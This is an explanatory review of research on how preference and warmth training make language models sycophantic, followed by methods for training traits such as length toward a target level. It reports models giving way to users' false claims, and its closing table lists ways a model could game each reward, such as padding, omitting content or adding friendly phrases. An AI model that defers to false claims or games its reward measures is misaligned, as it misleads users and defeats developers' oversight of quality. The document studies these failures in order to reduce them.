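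### How neutral-looking pairs can teach a model to give way

The jump from 12% to 32% in OLMo 3 is surprising because its preference data contain almost no examples of a model giving in to a user. Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs in the whole dataset in which a user corrected a fact, and in those the preferred answer was simply the better one. They also used an AI judge to detect agreement with the user, which appeared in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

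The explanation seems to be which models wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, OLMo 3's developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the tiny model's answers were preferred.

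Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other preference-training methods, including IPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Ordinary training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase, so most of the effect depends on the contrast with the rejected answers.

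This is consistent with the covariance theorem, which holds for any reward that training optimises exactly, but it casts doubt on the idea that the reward comes from judges openly favouring agreement. In OLMo 3, the reward apparently came to favour giving way to the user because of many small differences between two writers' styles. If so, removing suspicious examples is unlikely to help. Sycophancy did not fall when the researchers filtered out the 60,000 pairs most closely linked to the change.

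### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that when users pushed back against correct answers, preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 less so, although Blank and colleagues describe the fall in Tülu 3 as slight. They differ on the size of the increase in OLMo 3. Preference training multiplied its odds of giving way by about 3.5 in the test with short objections, but by only 1.15 in the test with escalating rebuttals. Those rebuttals include justifications and citations, which already moved the model most of the time before preference training. Odds allow for this higher starting rate, so the kind of objection probably matters too.

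The Tülu 3 results support the idea that the data are responsible. Its developers built their pairs from a varied pool of models, so the preferred answers did not all come from one sycophantic model. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, preference training more than doubled Tülu 3's sycophancy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the wider disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change, which depends on both how strongly the model favored its original answer and how far the user's claim moved it. Suppose a claim lowers the log-odds of the original answer against the suggested one by 2. A model that started at 1 changes its answer and a model that started at 3 does not, even though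 the claim moved both equally.

In 13 versions of open models from five families, training after the base stage made the typical lead of the model's preferred answer 2 to 20 times as large. A trained model can therefore flip less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. The larger lead makes the model harder to sway with bad suggestions, but also harder to correct when it is wrong.

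After separating the two quantities, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. When a claim appeared in the prompt before the question, base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training rarely changed which source got more weight. But when a user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or another answer, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version they tested gave way more often than its base model at the same level of certainty.

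When the user's objection named another answer, most of the trained models abandoned confident answers nearly as often as uncertain ones. Qwen2.5, however, abandoned almost all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones. This shows that a model can give in to users and still do so less often when its confidence is higher.

Here too, the training stage responsible varied between models. Tülu 3 gave way to the user most often after training on worked examples, and DPO then made this less common. OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, gave way more often after every stage. All of these models were small, and Yao and colleagues tested them only on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so the pattern may differ in the models that most people use.

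### Less sycophancy, less learning from evidence

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on many sycophancy tests. The version of OLMo 3 that gave way only 0.6% of the time may have been nearly that stubborn, but the test could not show whether it was, because it included only questions the model had answered correctly. To detect stubbornness, researchers also need cases in which the model is wrong and the user gives a good reason to change.

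Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it evidence for the right answer, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. They used DPO to train four open models on pairs that taught them to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

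| Training pairs | Questions | Gives in to pressure | Accepts a reference note | Accepts evidence as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Resist pressure | Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Resist pressure | Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Resist pressure | Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Both | Common misconceptions | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
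| Both | Little-known facts | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Both | Fact-checking | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Both | Mathematics | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

*Changes in percentage points. A fall is better in the first column of figures and a rise is better in the other two.*

Across the four models, training to resist pressure succeeded in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, the model also accepted at least one form of evidence less often, though sometimes only slightly. Training on both kinds of pair worked better, but it still failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations. Three of those failures were with Qwen3-8B. That model rarely gave in to pressure before training, and training it only to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four datasets.

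The evidence always supported the right answer, so the experiment didn't test whether models could reject a misleading note. The failures with both kinds of pair may also reflect this particular training data rather than an unavoidable conflict.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a similar link in commercial models. They attributed a suggested answer either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that measured only deference to users, but it also rejected most of the suggestions it had good reason to accept.

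Differences in firmness could explain some of the gap between these two models. But telling a single model not to defer to the user also lowered both rates, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across such interventions. The researchers also took two open models and set to zero 1,000 weights chosen only because removing them should reduce sycophancy. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources, even though their general abilities barely changed.

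They also tested whether models agree in order to please the person reading the answer, by telling them that only a private grader would see the reply and that the score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim influenced the answer about as much as before. The models therefore seem to give the claim too much weight as evidence. Preference training could still have taught them to do this, since a habit learned from users' approval may persist when no user will see the answer.

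### Balancing right and wrong opinions

If the user is mistaken in every training example, a model can get every example right by always disagreeing. Developers can prevent this by including users who are right. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built two preference pairs from each trivia question. In one, the user believed a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrected it, and in the other, the user believed the right answer and the preferred reply agreed. Always agreeing or always disagreeing matches only half the labels, so the model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to match them all.

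After DPO on 1,000 such pairs, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. These rates count only agreement with wrong opinions, so they do not show whether the models still agreed with users who were right. Because the pairs contain only bare assertions, they can teach a model when to accept a claim that it has already learned is true, but not how to respond to evidence that should change its answer. Ma and colleagues' combined training addresses how models respond to such evidence.

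Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect users can itself cause errors on questions the model is unsure about. Suppose the model's evidence is twice as likely if the user is wrong as if the user is right. In training, where half of users are right, the user then has a two-in-three chance of being wrong. But if 80% of real users are right, the same evidence means the user has a two-in-three chance of being right. A model that learned to expect half of users to be right would dispute claims it should accept. Developers could avoid this by matching the share of correct users in training to the share in real conversations, at least on questions that the model's own knowledge doesn't settle.

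### Training for warmth

Making a model friendlier can also make it more sycophantic, even without preference labels. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on these replies. Because the models learned from example replies, the results concern the trait itself and not the effect of preference optimisation.

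The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and requests about conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. When users stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, compared with 6.8 points when they gave no personal context and 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model.

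Several controls suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. Two of the models were also trained the same way on cold, concise replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Warm models gave shorter answers, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 7.0 points higher. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the warm version of Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on one of them. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

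*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports the same main finding under a more cautious title. The word "can" is apt because the experiment compared the original models with only one degree of added warmth, so it cannot show whether a smaller increase would do any harm. The experiment also did not reward the warm models for accuracy, and doing so might have prevented some of the errors.

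Accuracy showed no peak at moderate warmth, since the cold models did about as well as the originals or better. But in the experiment on relationship-seeking, people liked moderately warm models most. A developer who adds warmth because users ask for it may therefore gain approval and lose accuracy. The test OpenAI reported for the warmer GPT-5 measured flattery, but a model can avoid flattery and still confirm a sad user's false belief.

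## How can training aim at a level instead of a direction?

To train towards a level, developers can reward answers for being close to a target, keep the average level at the target, make the target depend on the prompt, or let the user set it. In each case, someone has to choose the target and find a way to measure the trait. Length is the easiest trait to measure because a program can count words. Even then, a model can learn to produce answers of the right length without the quality that length was supposed to represent.

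### Three shapes for a target reward

Suppose an answer has trait level t and the target is T. A triangle reward falls at a constant rate on either side of the target:

−a × |t − T|

A quadratic reward falls slowly near the target and faster further away:

−k × (t − T)²

A band has no penalty between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and falls at a constant rate outside them:

−a × max(0, L − t, t − U)

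The numbers a and k set the size of the penalties. The table uses a target of 250 words, or a band from 200 to 300, with a = 0.01 and k = 0.0001.

| Length (words) | Triangle penalty | Quadratic penalty | Band penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 260 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 350 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 450 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1,250 | 10 | 100 | 9.5 |

Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward was a triangle, and the squared-error reward for stated confidence contains a quadratic.

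Of the three, the triangle penalizes small misses the most, so a model trained on it may drop a useful clause just to reach 250 words. The quadratic penalty grows so large far from the target that a few very long answers can dominate training. The band doesn't penalize small differences in length, so the rest of the reward decides between those answers. This makes sense when the best length isn't known to the nearest ten words.

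Developers usually add a target reward to a reward for quality, which may itself still favour length. If the quality reward rises by 0.005 per word, the total peaks at 250 words with the triangle, 275 with the quadratic and 300 with the band. If the quality reward rises by 0.02 per word, the total peaks at 350 words with the quadratic, but keeps rising without limit with the triangle and the band. With the triangle, the peak stays exactly at the target until the quality reward rises faster than the triangle's side falls, and then there is no peak. With the quadratic, the peak moves gradually away from the target as the quality reward gets steeper, but there is always a peak if the quality reward rises at a constant rate.

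Some target rewards go flat far from the target. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, train models to follow length instructions with the reward

max(0, 1 − |t − T| / T)

With a target of 250 words, answers of 500 and 5,000 words both score zero. If all of a model's answers are longer than 500 words, this reward can't train it toward the shorter ones. The error is also relative to the target, so 50 extra words lower the score by 0.2 when the target is 250 words but only by about 0.01 when it is 4,000.

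### Why a cap is not enough

A saturating reward, such as a × min(t, T), rises with the trait t up to a target level T and then stays flat. An answer with twice the target level scores as high as one exactly at the target, so whether the trait stops there depends on the rest of the training.

In the word-count example, capping the faulty straight-line reward at 250 words lowers the mean length at β = 0.1 from 400 words to 255, because the KL penalty discourages answers much longer than the starting model's. But if a second reward, perhaps for thoroughness, adds 0.005 per word without a cap, the mean rises to 296 words at β = 0.1 and about 400 at β = 0.05. If too much of the trait does harm, a cap is not enough, and the reward has to decrease above the target.

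### Constraining the average

A target reward needs a weight. If the weight is too small, other rewards override the target, and if it is too large, the model neglects quality. Constrained training adjusts the weight automatically. Developers look for the highest average reward that meets a condition, such as an average length of T, and score each answer as

reward − λ × (t − T) / T

After each batch of answers, they update the multiplier λ:

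new λ = old λ + η × (average t − T) / T

where η is a step size. While the average is above the target, λ rises and long answers lose more reward. While the average is below the target, λ falls. If the developers let λ become negative, the score starts to favour longer answers. With a target of 250 words, an average of 300 and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.02 in one update.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used multipliers to keep rewards from rising too far. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. A quality score based on other automatic measures of language quality and variety replaced human judgment.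 When the researchers trained on either reward alone, this score rose and then fell. They set their targets at the reward levels where the score peaked, after adjusting for the correlation between the two rewards.

They then compared several constraints. The best two made closeness to the starting model the main goal and required each reward either to reach at least its target or to match it exactly. Both scored higher on quality than ordinary training and than a quadratic target reward with fixed weights. The exact version did slightly better than the "at least" version. Its multipliers could turn negative and push a reward back down, whereas under the "at least" version the intent reward drifted past its target, as it could under a cap.

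The method needs quite precise targets, and raising or lowering them by 10% gave worse results. Finding them took several training runs, although a search that adjusted the targets during a single run also did well. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version needs at least some access to a better measure of quality than the rewards.

A later test was less encouraging. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared constrained training with their own method. They used a large reward model in place of people and smaller reward models for training. The constraint kept the smaller model's score near its threshold, but the large model's score kept changing. Quality can therefore change while the constrained score stays steady, if the answers change in ways that score misses. Dai and colleagues also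 found that the multiplier made training unstable.

Their alternative penalises words that the reward model cannot judge from its training data. The smaller reward models agreed with the large one on about 76% of comparisons when answers contained only familiar word choices, but on 58% when answers contained some unfamiliar ones. A target is therefore more reliable if training also keeps answers within the range where the measure works.

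### What an average can hide

If half of a model's answers have 50 words and half have 450, the average is 250, so the multiplier would not change even though every answer is 200 words from the target. A penalty on each answer prevents this. With the values in the table of penalties, this model's average penalty is 2 under the triangle and 4 under the quadratic, while a model that always writes 250 words gets no penalty.

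Answers should not all be the same length, and a limit on average length leaves room for variation. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an average limit for this reason. The goal was to shorten the long reasoning that models write before answering mathematics problems, while still allowing more for hard problems.

Their first attempt used a linear cost like the one above, and the model's responses became extremely short. While λ is positive, a linear cost favours the shorter of two equally good responses even when both are well within the budget. The researchers therefore changed the cost to

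max(0, (length − budget) / budget)

which is a band with no lower limit. They still updated λ using the plain average, so that it fell when responses became short enough. They also limited how high λ could rise, so that a correct but long response would not score below a wrong one within the budget.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52% fewer tokens after this training, while its average score across four mathematics tests fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. The model wrote more on harder problems, with average length ranging from 1,556 tokens on a standard mathematics test to 3,976 on competition problems. The overall average of 2,462 was above the budget, which had applied only to the training problems. This approach works for limiting computing costs, but it doesn't penalize answers that are too short to be useful.

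Safety constraints based on averages have the same problem. Safe RLHF, a widely used method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then limits the average harm score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 paper on applying such constraints during text generation, describes newer methods that require a high-confidence guarantee or constrain the whole distribution of harm scores. Constraining the whole distribution of lengths could rule out the split between 50 and 450 words.

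*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the theory behind multipliers guarantees results only on average over successive versions of the model, but developers release one version. The paper replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that starts once the average passes its threshold. Individual answers can still be far from the target.

### Learning when length matters

A single target for every prompt would make some answers too long and others too short. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, try to learn the difference from preference pairs. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, gives each answer separate scores for quality and length, as ODIN does. ODIN discards the length score, but here another part of the reward model reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

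total score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

The weight can be large when a user asks for a detailed explanation and close to zero when the user asks for a single fact. The researchers tested the method on the WebGPT comparisons with Vicuna-7B, an open model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Mean answer length after training (tokens) |
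|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

*Answers averaged 198 tokens before this training.*

GPT-4o compared answers from the resulting language models. The adaptive model won 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary model, lost 28%, and tied the rest. ODIN won 28% of its comparisons with the ordinary model and lost 31%.

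The two kinds of pair in the table are less informative than their names suggest, because Bu and colleagues sorted pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by whether the prompt called for a long answer. A separate test provides better evidence. On questions about subjects such as cooking and law, the adaptive model's reliance on length followed differences in human ratings more closely than ODIN's did.

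This method still doesn't set a level. Training pushes the length score to rise with length, so the prompt mainly determines how strongly the reward favours longer answers. When a prompt gives the length score a large positive weight, strong optimisation could make answers too long.

A reward model can adapt to the prompt only if the prompt affects its scores. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the prompt often has little effect. They tested six reward models on preference pairs after replacing each prompt with "empty prompt" or an unrelated prompt. One model matched 63.9% of the labels with the original prompt, 64.1% with the empty one and 64.4% with the unrelated one. Each of the six models chose the same answer as it had with the original prompt at least 85% of the time. Always choosing the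 longer answer would have matched 59.8% of the labels.

Cai and colleagues' response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model uses preference data with length instructions added to the prompts. Conditioning on the response means comparing two prompts for the same answer, instead of two answers to the same prompt. For example, a 180-word answer should score higher when the user asks for at most 200 words than when the user asks for at most 100. Because the answer is the same in both cases, a general preference for long answers cannot explain the difference. They applied the method to reward models and to DPO, and both became better at judging quality and following length instructions.

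### Stating the length in the request

When a user asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, a few sentences or several pages could be appropriate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that such requests have no single right length, so models should learn to follow a stated length. Its training method, LIFT, builds new preference pairs from old ones.

Suppose judges preferred a 180-word answer to a 120-word one. LIFT makes one new pair by adding an instruction to use at most 190 words. Both answers satisfy it, so the 180-word answer still wins. LIFT makes a second pair with a limit between the two lengths, such as 150 words. The longer answer breaks this limit, so the label switches to the shorter one. If the judges had preferred the shorter answer, it would win both new pairs. The researchers then train with DPO on the original and new pairs.

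Llama 2 70B exceeded the stated limit in 65.8% of its answers after ordinary DPO and in 7.1% after LIFT. With limits a tenth of their original size, the ordinary DPO model exceeded nearly all of them, while the LIFT model exceeded fewer than 10%. LIFT also raised the model's win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%, but an answer over the limit lost automatically, so much of this gain reflects better compliance. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already followed most limits, the win rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.6%.

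LIFT covers only maximum lengths, and it has little effect when the user doesn't state one. On prompts without a length instruction, Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses averaged 285 words after LIFT and 308 after ordinary DPO.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead train a model to hit an exact length. Their target applies to the reasoning that a model writes while solving a mathematics problem. They add a number of tokens between 100 and 4,000 to each prompt and use the reward

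c − 0.0003 × |length − target|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer scores higher than a wrong answer of perfect length unless it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens, so correctness nearly always comes first.

In a second version, the number is a maximum length. The reward is c multiplied by a factor that equals 0.5 at the limit, rises to 1 for shorter responses and falls to 0 for longer ones. A wrong answer therefore gets a reward of 0, however short it is.

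With the exact version, average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics tests and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. Because these figures use averages, responses that are too long can cancel out ones that are too short. Aggarwal and Welleck also plotted individual response lengths for the mathematics tests, and most were close to the target.

Exact targets reduce accuracy because they give an easy problem as many tokens as a hard one. Accuracy was about 1% lower than for the same model trained without a length target. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the exact version solved 44.6% of problems, while *LACONIC*, which uses an average budget, solved 50.3% with fewer tokens.

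At least one company has used both versions of the reward in a commercial model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact reward, then about 100 with the maximum reward, for target lengths between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

*LARFT* extends exact length targets to finished pieces of writing between 10 and 4,000 words long. Zhang and colleagues argue that models miss length targets partly because they judge the length of their own text poorly. *LARFT* therefore saves the answers a model writes during training and also trains the model to count the words in them. This counting task has the most weight early on and fades out as training continues.

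Across four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scores on three tests of length instructions rose by an average of 20.9 points, 4.6 points better than the strongest alternative based on reinforcement learning. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by about 1.5 points.

The reward in *LARFT* measures only length. A model could easily reach 4,000 words by repeating a sentence, so the researchers discard highly repetitive answers. More varied padding could still earn the full reward, but separate ratings of writing quality rose by 2.2 points, so padding does not seem to have been a serious problem in these tests.

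### Traits that are harder to measure

Target rewards can also control style if developers can measure it as a number. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (Gu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rewrite text at one of four reading levels, from elementary school to college, or one of five sentiment levels, from very negative to very positive.

They measured reading level with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which depends on the length of sentences and words. The reward was

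exp(−(t − T)² / (2σ²))

where σ sets how quickly it falls. This curve behaves like the quadratic near the target and flattens out far from it. For sentiment, the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text was at the target level. The researchers also rewarded vocabulary typical of that level and similarity in meaning to the original text.

The trained model's average distance from the target reading level was up to 64% smaller than that of GPT-4o-mini, which received only written instructions. But the researchers used the same formula to train the model and to grade it, so a model could improve its score by splitting long sentences without making the ideas easier to follow.

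The sentiment reward depends only on the probability of the target level, so if the target is mild praise, a furious complaint can score the same as a rave review. The reward for similar meaning can also miss omissions, because it checks whether each word in the new text resembles something in the original, but not whether the new text covers everything in the original.

### A target for each person

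People with different tastes need different targets. PAL, the reward model based on ideal points, learns each person's ideal point from their choices. To avoid starting from scratch with every user, Chen and colleagues represent each ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes shared by all users. If the prototypes were 80 and 400 words, for example, a person with weights of 75% and 25% would have an ideal length of 160 words.

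PAL's actual ideal points are positions in a representation it learns from comparisons, so they can combine many traits. In one version, the prototypes also change with the prompt. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward model. The weights cannot be negative and must add to one, so a user's ideal point cannot lie beyond the prototypes. In the length example, PAL could not represent someone who wanted 600 words.

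PAL worked well when tastes clearly differed. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of images to create groups of users with different tastes. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a reward model that assumed all users had the same taste. Modelling different tastes barely helped on real comparisons of text summaries, where accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype and 59.7% with five.

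The researchers suggest that developers hide real differences in people's preferences when they collect data under strict guidelines that tell people what to prefer. In one large set of image comparisons, people disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs that more than one person had labelled. The experiments tested how well PAL predicts choices, not whether training a language model on its scores gives users better answers.

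Developers can also let users choose the level. In December 2025, OpenAI added "more", "less" and "default" settings to ChatGPT for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). Each setting is meant to change one trait without affecting others. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, reducing warmth makes the tone more neutral without changing how long or complete the responses are.

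These settings specify a direction from the default rather than a level. A user who finds the default slightly too warm may find "less" slightly too cold. The same setting may also produce a different level of warmth if OpenAI changes the default.

OpenAI's documentation does not explain how the company trains models to follow these settings. ChatGPT might only add a written instruction to the conversation, or OpenAI might also use preference pairs or target rewards. The difference could affect accuracy, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm increased errors more consistently than instructing them to be warm.

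### Who sets the target, and how a model could game it

| Method | Who or what sets the target | How developers measure the trait | How a model could satisfy the measure without the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, quadratic or band for length | Developer | Word or token count | Pad or cut an answer to fit |
| Constrained reward scores | Developer, using a better measure of quality | Average reward-model score | Keep the score steady while quality falls |
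| Average token budget | Developer | Token count | Guess on some problems to offset long responses to others |
| Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation | Judges' past choices; no fixed level | Learned length score | Pad answers to prompts with a large length weight |
| Response-conditioned Bradley-Terry | User's length instruction | Learned score | Copy features that the reward model associates with following the instruction |
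| LIFT | User's maximum | Word count | Leave out important content |
| L1 | User's target or maximum | Token count and correctness | Fill the reasoning with needless checks |
| LARFT | User's target | Word count | Add varied padding |
| Reading level and sentiment | User's chosen level | Formula or classifier | Split sentences, or use stock emotional words |
| PAL | Each person's past choices | Distance in a learned representation | Imitate the surface features of answers the person chose |
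| ChatGPT settings | User, relative to OpenAI's default | Not stated in OpenAI's documentation | Add friendly phrases without paying attention to the user's problem |

Separate quality ratings, like those in *LARFT*, can reveal some of this gaming, but not whether the target is right, because judges may prefer a higher level than the one that serves users best.

None of these methods sets a target for agreement with the user, where the right response depends on who is right.
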